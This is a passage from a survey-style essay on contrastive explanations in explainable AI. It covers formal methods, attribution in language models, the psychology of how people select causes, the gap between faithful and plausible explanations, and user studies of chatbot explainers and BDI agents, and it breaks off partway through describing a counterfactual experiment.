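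In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) present a method that reports what two instances share as well as how they differ. It returns three statements, θ, θ′ and χ. The first two are the contrast, and χ is the shared context. Together, θ and χ must be true of the first instance and guarantee its class, and θ′ and χ must do the same for the second. The method minimizes the total length of the three statements and breaks ties by choosing the longest χ.

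For the fly and the bee, with only four possible animals, one solution is

- θ: no stinger
- θ′: a stinger
- χ: five eyes.

A stinger alone guarantees Bee, so we could also move "five eyes" into θ and leave χ empty without changing the total length. The tie-break favors a longer χ, which keeps the eyes in the shared part, where they can't be mistaken for a difference between the two animals.

When there is only one instance, Geibinger and colleagues offer two versions of the problem, because the shortest reasons and the smallest changes can differ. Suppose a program labels any bird with a pouch under its beak a pelican. It labels a bird a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. A large white bird with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing is therefore a pelican. Removing the pouch and making the bird small would turn it into a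 seagull, since it already has a white body and webbed feet. But the shortest complete reason for calling any bird a seagull is "no pouch, small, grey wing". The version that compares reasons gives this answer, even though it also requires changing the wing.

The version that looks for changes yields a targeted CXp with the fewest possible features if the input describes the instance completely. Its answers are better for finding out how close a case was, while users learn more from the other version about what the program counts as a seagull. Both versions require a lot of computation. Geibinger and colleagues prove that even simplified forms belong to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than the ones ordinary logic solvers are built for. Their case studies used decision trees with only three or four levels.

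*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different kind of program, a knowledge base written in a *description logic*. It contains general rules as well as statements about individuals. In the paper's example, a company hires anyone who is qualified and an AI expert, and people count as AI experts if they publish or work in an AI field. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice, who publishes in machine learning, got the job and Bob, who publishes in mathematics, did not.

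To explain why Alice was hired and not Bob, the method first finds the statements that prove Alice was hired. It then finds what would have to be added to prove the same of Bob, such as "Bob publishes in machine learning". Next, it substitutes one name for the other and removes any statements that then match. Without this substitution, "Alice is qualified" and "Bob is qualified" would stay in the answer, because they are different statements. The remaining answer is that Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob does not.

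Peter Lipton could not fully define "corresponding", but here the word has a precise meaning. A statement about Bob corresponds to one about Alice if swapping the names turns one into the other. This definition works only where somebody has already written the facts in matching terms, so it doesn't solve the general problem. But it is clearly better than comparing two separate explanations, which might have no terms in common.

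The method also divides the answer into four parts: statements that support the fact, true statements that would support the foil, missing statements that the foil would need, and conflicts that the foil would create. For example, if the knowledge base also included a rule that nobody can be both a theorist and an AI expert, making Bob an AI expert would contradict the record of his work in mathematics, and the explanation would include this conflict.

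When there are several possible answers, Mahmood and colleagues prefer the one in which the foil's reasons most resemble the fact's. They therefore choose "Bob doesn't publish in machine learning" over "Bob doesn't work in machine learning", although changing either fact would have got him hired. They tested the method on 41 public knowledge bases of up to 10,000 statements. It took 0.4 seconds on average, and the foil typically lacked just one statement. Conflicts arose in 4% of cases. The tests measured size and speed, so they don't show whether people find such answers helpful.

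### Explaining a decision and advising on it

Bob may care less about how he differs from Alice than about how to get hired next time. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024) distinguish these two requests in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, a paper on home automation. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the fact occurred rather than the foil, and a *counterfactual explanation* identifies which earlier events would have brought the foil about. When their system does something the user didn't expect, its explanation gives the conditions that triggered that action, but not necessarily those that would have triggered the expected one.

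Researchers use these terms inconsistently, so it is safer to check what an answer contains than to rely on its name. Geibinger and colleagues point out that researchers also call a CXp a "counterfactual explanation" or a "necessary reason".

A good contrastive answer can still be bad advice. It may cite a difference that rules out the foil, such as the fly's missing stinger, when changing it would not be enough to produce the foil. A CXp names features but not the values they should take, and giving the fly eight eyes would not make it a beetle. The cited difference may also be impossible or too hard to change. For Bob, taking a job in AI could be much easier than publishing in machine learning, but the preference for similar reasons leaves out that option because Alice didn't take it.

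Advice should therefore be limited to changes the person can make, and should recommend the easiest one that is certain to be enough. An explanation has no such restriction, and may have to cite something nobody can change, such as an applicant's age.

### Why this word rather than that one

Large language models produce text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. We can treat each step as classification with a very large number of classes. The fact is the token the model produced, and the foil is another token it could have produced. For most methods, the answer is a map of which parts of the input pushed the model towards the fact and away from the foil.

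Such a map can easily look contrastive without being so. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, studied models that translate speech. An Italian translation of "I am curious" needs either the feminine *curiosa* or the masculine *curioso*. To find which parts of the recording decided between them, the researchers masked pieces of the audio and measured how the probabilities of the two words changed. The usual score, which Yin and Neubig proposed in 2022, subtracts the drop in the foil's probability from the drop in the fact's probability.

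The usual score, the drop in the fact's probability minus the drop in the foil's, fails when the fact is much more likely than the foil. Suppose the model gives *curiosa* (the fact) a probability of 0.90 and *curioso* (the foil) 0.01, and masking one sound halves both. The sound has no bearing on the choice of gender, since *curiosa* is still 90 times as likely. But the score is 0.45 − 0.005 = 0.445, almost the same as if we had ignored the foil. Conti and colleagues instead measured the change in the fact's share of the two probabilities, *p*(fact) / (*p*(fact) + *p*(foil)). Masking the sound doesn't change this share, so their score is zero.

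On translations from English to French, maps made with the usual score had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that used no foil, compared with 0.33 for maps made with the new score. The researchers then masked the 5% of the audio that the new score ranked highest. Among cases where the model still produced one of the two words, it switched from feminine to masculine over 70% of the time, but the rate for the opposite switch never rose much above 30%. They suggest that the model may use the masculine by default, in which case nothing in the recording caused the choice and there is nothing to mask. Answering "Why masculine rather than feminine?" would then require pointing to something the speaker's voice lacked, or to the training data.

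In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the same kind of question about mistakes that language models make on standard tests. They subtracted the logit of a correct token from the logit of the wrong one, and traced the difference back through the network to the words of the input. Contributions that raise both logits equally cancel out. The difference depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it also avoids the problem with *curiosa*.

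The hard part was finding a foil, the token to put in place of the wrong one. Tan and colleagues looked for the first token at which the model's answer went wrong, using proposals that four language models made and people checked. They accepted a replacement only if the model went on to a correct answer after the swap and had originally given the wrong token at least 2.7 times the replacement's probability. Only about a fifth of the 926 failures in following instructions, acting as an agent, mathematics and programming had a replacement that met both conditions. The share was 41% in mathematics but 17% in the agent tasks, where the input averaged over 12,000 tokens.

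For the cases that passed, the maps were informative about some failures but not others. The models were far smaller than the leading systems, with fewer than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a looser rule for choosing foils would have admitted more cases. Even so, the low pass rate suggests that many mistakes don't consist of one wrong word with one right alternative. A user who asks why a model recommended one treatment rather than another is contrasting whole answers, which may differ in hundreds of tokens.

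Longer answers raise another difficulty because the model's own earlier words become part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues that a score for an input word has no fixed meaning until we specify what it explains. If the question is why the model chose the next token, its earlier words are real inputs and may have contributed most to the choice. But suppose a model writes "the patient is allergic to penicillin" by mistake and then recommends another drug. A map that highlights the word "allergic" correctly explains why the model named that drug, but doesn't tell the user why it wrote that the patient was allergic.

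## How people select causes and explain them in conversation

Naming a foil narrows the causes worth citing, but several may remain. In Miller's table, spiders differ from beetles in their legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings, yet ExplAgent mentioned only the legs. If the program relied on all four features, each would satisfy Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, so some other criterion must explain the choice of legs. According to Miller, people routinely choose one or two causes from a long list, and different people choose in similar ways.

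Germund Hesslow held that the best explanation brings out the most differences between fact and foil. By that standard, ExplAgent should have given all four. In practice, people tend to mention less when they explain. In an experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, some participants described robots while others explained why the robots belonged to a category. Those who explained mentioned fewer features overall and concentrated on the ones that set the categories apart.

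People must still choose which distinguishing feature to cite. Cimpian and Salomon argue that people favour lasting features of the thing itself, partly because these come to mind easily. When asked why they find spiders scary, people are more likely to mention the legs than their parents' fear of spiders, although the fear tends to run in families. The same bias would lead people to explain the label Spider by citing "eight legs", even if the program had relied on the web in the background.

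### Which causes people pick

Much of the evidence about selection comes from stories about accidents. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, a truck driven by a teenager under the influence of drugs hits and kills a Mr. Jones. In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in the other he had taken his normal route but left early. Participants imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "If only". Those who read about the unusual route changed the route more often, and those who read about the early departure changed the time more often. Other participants, who took the perspective of the teenager's family, more often changed something the teenager had done.

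The psychologist Denis Hilton counted more than 20 events and 30 causes in the story, which is only a few paragraphs long. People ignored nearly all of them and picked what was abnormal. Intention can matter even more. Girotto and colleagues described a Mr. Bianchi, who came home late to find his wife unconscious and could not save her. He had chosen to stop at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. When participants imagined how things could have turned out differently, they overwhelmingly changed the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. They were less inclined to change a stop forced by an asthma attack.

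Wishing an event undone is not quite the same as explaining it. Hilton and colleagues studied explanation more directly by asking people to rate explanations of an accident on an icy road. Participants preferred the explanation that someone had deliberately sprayed the road to the explanation that someone had accidentally spilled water, and they rated a storm lowest.

Miller also reviews criteria that have less to do with human behaviour. Suppose a beetle grows unusually long wings only if it is kept warm and has at least one of two mutations. Warmth is *necessary*, but neither mutation is, because the other could take its place. Peter Lipton holds that people prefer to cite the warmth, even if they know which mutation the beetle had. The philosopher James Woodward adds that people like causes that are *sufficient* by themselves, so a third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature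 would be an even better explanation. A cause is *robust* if it would have had the same effect under somewhat different conditions.

These three criteria have close counterparts among feature rules. A feature that appears in every sufficient reason is necessary for the label. A feature that is a sufficient reason by itself is sufficient in Woodward's sense. An anchor's precision is something like robustness, because it measures how often the prediction stays the same when the other features change.

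*Responsibility* turns necessity into a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern define a cause's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. With the alarm that goes off if any of ten sensors detects smoke, *N* is 0 when only one sensor detects it, so that sensor has a responsibility of 1. If all ten detect smoke, the other nine would have to be clear before the alarm depended on any one of them, so each has a responsibility of 1/10. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the formula with teams whose members each counted the triangles in a picture and won or lost together. The formula predicted how much responsibility participants assigned to each player better than two rival models did, one of which was based on the error in the player's count.

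A program could compute some of these criteria quite easily. It could check how rare a feature value was in the training set, or count the changes used to measure responsibility. Miller suggests prioritizing features that record somebody's deliberate act, which for a loan might mean a missed payment. But an unusual or deliberate feature may have had no effect on the prediction. The three-step arthropod classifier never checks the wings, so unusual wings can't affect its prediction. The criteria can therefore help rank the features that made a difference, but they can't reliably identify those features.

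### What the claim about probabilities implies

Miller's conclusion that probabilities probably don't matter concerns both whether a statistic is a good answer to a why-question and whether people prefer the explanation most likely to be true.

Miller borrows an example from Josephson and Josephson. Someone draws a red ball from a bag that contains only red balls, and asks why it is red. "All the balls in the bag are red" explains why the person drew a red ball, but it is a poor answer to the question because it doesn't mention anything that made this ball red. "Somebody painted it" is better. Similarly, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%.

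A statistic can therefore explain an outcome if it describes something that helped to cause that outcome. ExplAgent's remark that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled Spider does this, because those labels led the program to link eight legs with spiders. If the user had asked why the animal was a spider, the same remark would be as unsatisfying as the first answer about the ball.

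So the claim is compatible with causal explanations of statistical models. If changing the number of legs from eight to six changes a classifier's output, the number of legs is a cause of that output, however the classifier acquired its rule. The claim also isn't a reason to hide probabilities from users. A confidence of 60% doesn't explain why the program answered Spider, but an entomologist who sees it has a reason to look at the picture again.

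The evidence on likelihood is less clear. In one of Miller's examples, people explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 by its faulty seals and not by the oxygen in the air, although the role of oxygen is more certain. According to Hilton, they do so because the listener already takes the oxygen for granted. This shows that a cause can be irrelevant even if it is certain, but not that people do not care whether an explanation is true.

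More troubling is that people sometimes prefer a simple explanation even when a more complex one is more likely. Read and Marcus-Newhall described a woman called Cheryl who was gaining weight, tired and nauseous. Participants preferred the single explanation that she was pregnant to the combined explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. Tania Lombrozo pointed out that they might just have thought three problems at once were less likely than one. In her own experiments on symptoms, she gave some participants figures implying that the combination was more likely. Many still chose the single cause, though the preference weakened, and it weakened again when she told participants the probability of the combination directly.

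The preference for simple explanations thus seems to come partly from the difficulty of combining probabilities, which is a poor reason for a program to imitate it. A doctor may have to guess at the cause of a symptom, but a program explaining its own output can often check which explanations are true and choose the simplest of those. It can't do this when the explanation comes from an approximation, such as a local foil tree, so the probability that the explanation is true then matters a great deal.

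### Explaining to a particular listener

Hilton argued that explaining differs from finding causes because it requires somebody to explain them to. The explainer first works out why the event happened and then tries to close a gap in the other person's knowledge. In this second stage, Hilton thought, people follow the rules of cooperative conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice, known as *Grice's maxims*:

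- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Slugoski and colleagues tested whether explainers adjust to what the listener knows. Participants read a police report about George, who was charged with assault after a fight at school. The report covered both his character and the circumstances of the fight. Participants then explained the assault to someone they believed was another participant, who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances or about neither. They tended to cite whatever they thought the listener didn't know, so explanations of the same event differed between listeners without anyone having to say anything false.

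With a classifier, the user may lack information about the input or about the program. Halpern and Pearl represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations that the person considers possible, and an explanation helps by ruling some of them out. A user who knows the program's rules but hasn't seen image J needs to learn that the animal has eight legs. A user who can see the image may not know that the program labels eight-legged animals Spider. The answer "Because it has eight legs" helps both users, but it helps the second only because they can infer the rule from the fact that ExplAgent mentioned the legs.

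How a listener takes an explanation also depends on whether they accept the fact being explained. Antaki and Leudar give the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on", which is an explanation for someone who has felt the water and an argument for someone who doubts that it is hot. Likewise, a user who doubts the label Spider may hear "it has eight legs" as evidence that the animal is a spider. Wording can reduce this confusion. In an example from Malle and colleagues, a speaker explaining why a woman went back indoors can say that her key is still there or that she thinks it is. Only the first wording suggests that the speaker agrees with her. "The program counted eight legs" is therefore safer than "the animal has eight legs" unless somebody has checked.

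### When more information makes an explanation weaker

A true but irrelevant fact can mislead listeners who assume that everything they hear is relevant. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Participants who also received irrelevant facts about the student made less extreme predictions, higher for the student who studied 3 hours and lower for the one who studied 31. In a later study by Tetlock and colleagues, this *dilution effect* disappeared among participants who were told that the facts had been picked at random.

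This is another reason to remove the unnecessary conditions from a decision tree's path, since they may lead users to give less weight to the conditions that mattered. The experiments measured predictions about a student, so it is only a reasonable guess that the effect extends to explanations of a classifier.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues found in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) that even a relevant argument for an answer can make it seem less plausible. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had the language model GPT-4o write arguments for and against every answer. One question asked where somebody without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was a bedroom. People then gave 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Arguments for the right answers lowered their average rating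 by 0.26 points for one set of questions and 0.44 for the other.

Palta and colleagues suggest that the maxim of quantity may be responsible for the drop in ratings. When someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, they seem to imply that it is only plausible. However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters could explain some of the drop.

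### Working out the foil

To give a relevant explanation, an explainer also has to know which foil the listener has in mind. When a user asks only "Why P?", Miller suggests assuming that the foil is whatever normally happens. If a patient asks why a program diagnosed glaucoma, an eye disease, the explanation could compare the patient with typical people who don't have it. In some settings, a user's gaze or gestures might help identify the foil. Peter Lipton remarks that fact and foil usually have similar histories, which makes an outcome that nearly occurred a more likely foil.

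These clues can conflict. A patient may be wondering why a healthy sister of nearly the same age doesn't have glaucoma. If the program instead compares the patient with typical people without glaucoma, and they are younger, its answer may be about age. A program that guesses which comparison the user has in mind should therefore state it in the answer ("rather than Beetle") so that the user can correct it.

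Asking the user is more reliable, and the reply can supply more than the foil. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a method for text classifiers in which the user names a foil and marks the words that seem to support it. The program then runs the model on those words alone. If the model doesn't predict the foil, the user learns that those words aren't enough to produce that prediction. If the model does predict the foil, the program searches for the shortest addition that restores the original prediction.

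An automatic version chooses the starting words itself. In one example, the model had wrongly classified a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones as science and technology. The automatic version found that the model would have answered Business without the headline, and that adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to restore the mistake. A developer could learn a lot from that, because it shows which words outweighed the evidence for the right answer.

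### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

All these findings describe what satisfies a listener, which may not be what produced the prediction. The arguments in the common-sense experiment also made wrong answers seem more plausible, by almost half a point on average. An explanation chosen for its effect on people could likewise make a wrong prediction seem more plausible.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg separate two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation shows the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

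An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the predictions.

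They conclude that people's judgements should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. This seems too strong for small models, since someone who knows the three-step arthropod classifier can easily see that "because it has two wings" misdescribes how it works. Their argument is much harder to reject for a large neural network.

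Miller goes against this advice by allowing explanations that are less likely but more convincing. Miller also suggests that a system meant to build trust might give simplicity and fit with prior beliefs as much weight as likelihood, or even more. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that users want to understand a decision, not to be persuaded of it, so designing explanations to be plausible serves a different aim from the users' own. They call this mismatch an ethical issue and say that, when the model is wrong, it makes a difference like that between an innocent mistake and a lie.

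The risk may be greater if people regard a program as neutral. Dodd and Bradshaw gave people an account of a car accident from either a bystander or one of the drivers. Participants later recalled false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, but not those in the driver's.

Jacovi and Goldberg have the better argument when it comes to explaining predictions. But they also draw on the psychology in Miller's survey to show that faithfulness is not enough. They examine models in which one part selects words from a text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers had considered the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part received nothing else.

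Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a model whose first part selects words from a review and whose second part labels the review using only those words. The review praises an interesting film about the history of Iran and complains only that its running time is disappointingly short. The first part could choose a negative label because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed", which leads the second part to the same label. The second part would have used "disappointed", but readers would get the wrong idea of what decided the label. As a partial check on real models, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict the models' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. For news stories in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, although this doesn't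 prove that the models used it.

Their remedy is to make the prediction from the whole text first, and then find words that alone lead the model to the same prediction. Readers can safely take those words as evidence for the prediction. But the method could still highlight "disappointed" and leave out "Iran". In the imagined example, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label, so a search for CXps would expose the problem.

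An explainer can first find explanations that are true of the model and then use the psychological criteria to choose among them. Choosing among true explanations can still hide things. If a refusal has dozens of CXps, a bank could always show the least embarrassing one, so the applicant, or at least a regulator, should be able to see the others.

With large language models, the first step, identifying what caused an answer, is uncertain. A common test of an explanation's faithfulness deletes the words it cites and checks whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that this is unreliable, because a model may give the same answer from background knowledge, or change its answer when a comma is missing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open problem, since the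 available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions vary between tasks and models. The reasoning that many models write out before answering doesn't solve the problem. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites studies in which such text omitted factors that had affected the answer, and others in which readers couldn't tell what had caused what as the model wrote it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a language model's explanation as an argument for people to evaluate. A doctor, for example, could receive the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then decide. This is sensible when the reader can check the argument against other evidence, such as the patient's records. It helps much less when someone wants to know why a model turned down their loan, and Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

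### Conversational explainers

Programs have explained things in dialogue since at least the early 1990s, when Alison Cawsey developed EDGE. It kept a record of what the user knew and updated it when the user answered its questions or asked for clarification. EDGE was closer to a tutor than to a program explaining its own decisions, and Cawsey tried it on only a few people. More recent systems include TalkToModel, which matches a typed question to a suitable analysis of a model, and InterroLang, which does something similar for language models.

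Such systems can answer the next question without correcting a misunderstanding of the last answer. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. They interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, using three kinds of explanation. *Feature importance* shows how much each feature raised or lowered the applicant's score. A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest changes that would reach a target score. An *ICE curve* (individual conditional expectation) shows how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

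The participants mostly understood what each explanation showed, but when they wanted something it didn't show, they rarely noticed that it was missing. Seven of the nine assumed that the features in the smallest set of changes had mattered most to the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape of the ICE curves and assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to others. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, because reading them correctly depends on details they leave out. Grice's maxim of relation may also help explain these assumptions, since people normally expect the information they receive to answer their question.

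Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably help. Participants tended to settle on one they liked and use the others to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either, because it never told participants why the first explanation couldn't answer their question.

Xuan and colleagues then built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot explains why not and then provides an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature importance or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation, another used a chatbot that just pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and the last used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without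 the chatbot. For six of these, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation":

| Group | Correct "cannot tell" answers, feature importance | Correct "cannot tell" answers, ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Navigator users also did better on the four questions that the explanation could answer, by about 13 percentage points for both kinds. Their advantage therefore can't come only from the chatbot's repeated mention of limits, which might teach people to answer "cannot tell" more often. A difference in effort is harder to rule out, because the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. No online group had a chatbot that supplied the second explanation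 without pointing out the limits of the first, so the evidence that supplying it isn't enough comes from only nine interviews.

Over three-quarters of the questions people typed to the two chatbots asked for information that wasn't in the explanation on screen. A program that offers only one kind of explanation will therefore often leave users guessing. Even with the full Navigator, users incorrectly answered more than a third of the "cannot tell" questions.

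## Experiments on whether contrastive explanations help people

Xuan and colleagues asked questions that had right and wrong answers, so they could measure what the users of their chatbot had understood. Many other experiments on explanations ask people for their opinions instead. A user of the arthropod program might like a short answer, trust the program more because of it and feel that its labels make sense, yet have no idea what label it will give the next picture. It therefore helps to keep four outcomes apart:

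- *Preference*: which explanation people choose or rate more highly.
- *Trust*: how far people say they trust the system, or how often they rely on it when they have a choice.
- *Self-reported understanding*: how well people think they understand the system.
- *Measured ability*: how well people predict what the system will do, or how good their decisions are.

Even the two measures of ability can diverge, since someone who can predict a bad model perfectly will still make bad decisions by following it. Researchers call predicting a model's output *forward simulation*, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it to test anchors. It can be hard even with an explanation. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they guessed a model's output from five features and, in most sessions, an explanation. Some students who were shown each feature's importance to a prediction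 ignored the features' values and learned patterns in the importance scores alone. One decided that a wine was type 1 whenever "vinegar taint" mattered more than alcohol. Such a rule is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some students became confused and stopped using the explanations.

### Early comparisons

Well before Miller's survey, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared answers to "why" and "why not" questions in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*. They showed more than 200 people examples of a system's behaviour and then tested their understanding of it. Explanations of why the system had done something improved both understanding and trust. People who learned why it had *not* done something else understood it less well, though they still performed adequately. This counts slightly against the idea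 that contrastive answers are always better, although a "why not" answer alone covers only half of a contrast.

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa et al., 2021) tested two styles of contrastive explanation, rules and example cases, in a system that gave advice on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither style led to better decisions than no explanation. Both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. An experiment that counted only how often people took the advice would not have revealed this problem.

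The effect of an explanation also depends on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes an experiment in which rules produced more trust than examples when people made decisions with the system's help. Examples produced more trust in *proxy tasks*, where people only guessed the system's output. Rules and examples both helped people and the system perform well together, with no significant difference between them.

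### How a foil filters an explanation

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that compared contrastive answers directly with full ones. The answers explained the actions of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that choose actions by going through a tree of goals and ways to achieve them. A full explanation of an action lists the goals it served, the conditions that made it possible and the preferences that decided between the available options.

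In one example, a robot can get free coffee from a kitchen, better free coffee from the office of a colleague called Ann, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, which can be the robot's own or a colleague's. The robot picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full answer has six parts. If the person asks why it didn't get a colleague's card instead, only two remain:

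| Part of the full answer | Kept for the foil "a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|
| The robot wanted kitchen coffee | No, either card would serve this goal |
| A staff card was available | No, both options depend on this |
| Ann was not in her office | No, this only rules out office coffee |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | No, either card leads to the kitchen |
| It had its own card | Yes |
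| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Yes |

The method uses the foil to filter the answer. It finds the point in the tree where the routes to the fact and the foil separate, removes the goals and conditions above that point that both routes share, and keeps the reasons for the choice made there. It also drops the conditions for the robot's earlier actions, assuming that a person who asks about one action found nothing surprising before it. If the person doesn't name a foil, the method considers every possible foil and keeps any part of the answer that it would keep for at least one of them.

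To see how much this shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees with at least 20 nodes each, and compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every possible foil. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median contrastive one stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became, which is an advantage for complicated systems. However, we can't tell from the number of parts whether the ones that remain are the ones a person needs.

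### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff therefore ran an online experiment and received 161 responses. The analysis excluded 30 from people who failed at least one attention check and another 27 from people whose answers to the short and long questions about trust disagreed too much, leaving 104. The second exclusion is a slight worry because trust was one of the outcomes under study.

Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and the last got none. In one scenario, the robot mixed the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation was just that it did not have a mixer. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for all six scenarios and said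 which they preferred.

| Outcome | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Preference | Contrastive preferred in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
| Trust | Higher for both systems |
| Self-reported understanding | Higher in one scenario of six |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two scenarios of six |

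The result for understanding is weak, since one modest difference in six separate tests could easily be due to chance. The result for trust is more consistent. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, it was 3.0 for one system and 3.17 for the other. (The paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which system, but both are lower than either contrastive figure.)

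People who got no explanation had a median trust of 3.33 in the robot and 3.5 in the drone. Winikoff writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with none, but neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to trust. In two scenarios, however, people who got a full explanation were significantly less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who got none. So the contrastive explanations may have done well in this experiment mainly because the full ones did badly.

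The systems in the scenarios behaved sensibly, so more trust was probably appropriate. The experiment can't show whether a short contrastive answer would also make people trust a robot that had made a mistake, and it didn't test whether anyone could predict what the robot would do next.

### When the foil is not the one people expected

The two scenarios in which people preferred full explanations suggest what went wrong. In one, a robot used a spatula to flip a pancake that was ready to turn. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it in the air, but the explanation didn't mention this. Winikoff suggests that participants had not considered this foil. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake now, instead of leaving it to cook, would want to know that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed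 that information.

The other scenario seems to have the same fault. The drone had accepted a request to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. According to the contrastive explanation, it flew there instead of charging because it was not at the station. The filter removed the low battery from the explanation because it is a reason both to charge and to fly to the charger. Yet most people would surely have wondered why the drone wasn't guiding the rescuer, and the low battery was the answer. Here the explanation did state its foil, so a reader can at least see that it answers a different question.

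This supports the advice to let users name the foil. It also means the experiment tested contrastive answers to questions nobody had asked, so it may underestimate how useful such answers are to someone with a particular foil in mind. Winikoff speculates, however, that long or complicated full explanations reduce confidence, and cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations contained things people already knew.

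Contrastive explanations may also help with some judgements and not others. Winikoff summarises research on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people who got contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people who got plain "why" explanations. But they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

### Single changes and ranges of changes

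Counterfactual explanations have had more testing, with mixed results. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds. A *point counterfactual* gives one altered input, such as the same house with a particular smaller floor area. An *interval counterfactual* gives a range of values for each feature. In the experiment, both kinds described changes that would lower a model's predicted price for a house by 50,000.

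The researchers assigned 236 people at random to get point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. The experiment had three stages:

1. For 20 houses, participants saw the features, the model's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. For another 20, they saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
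3. For 30 more, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or to do it themselves. In half of these cases, three of the ten features were hidden.

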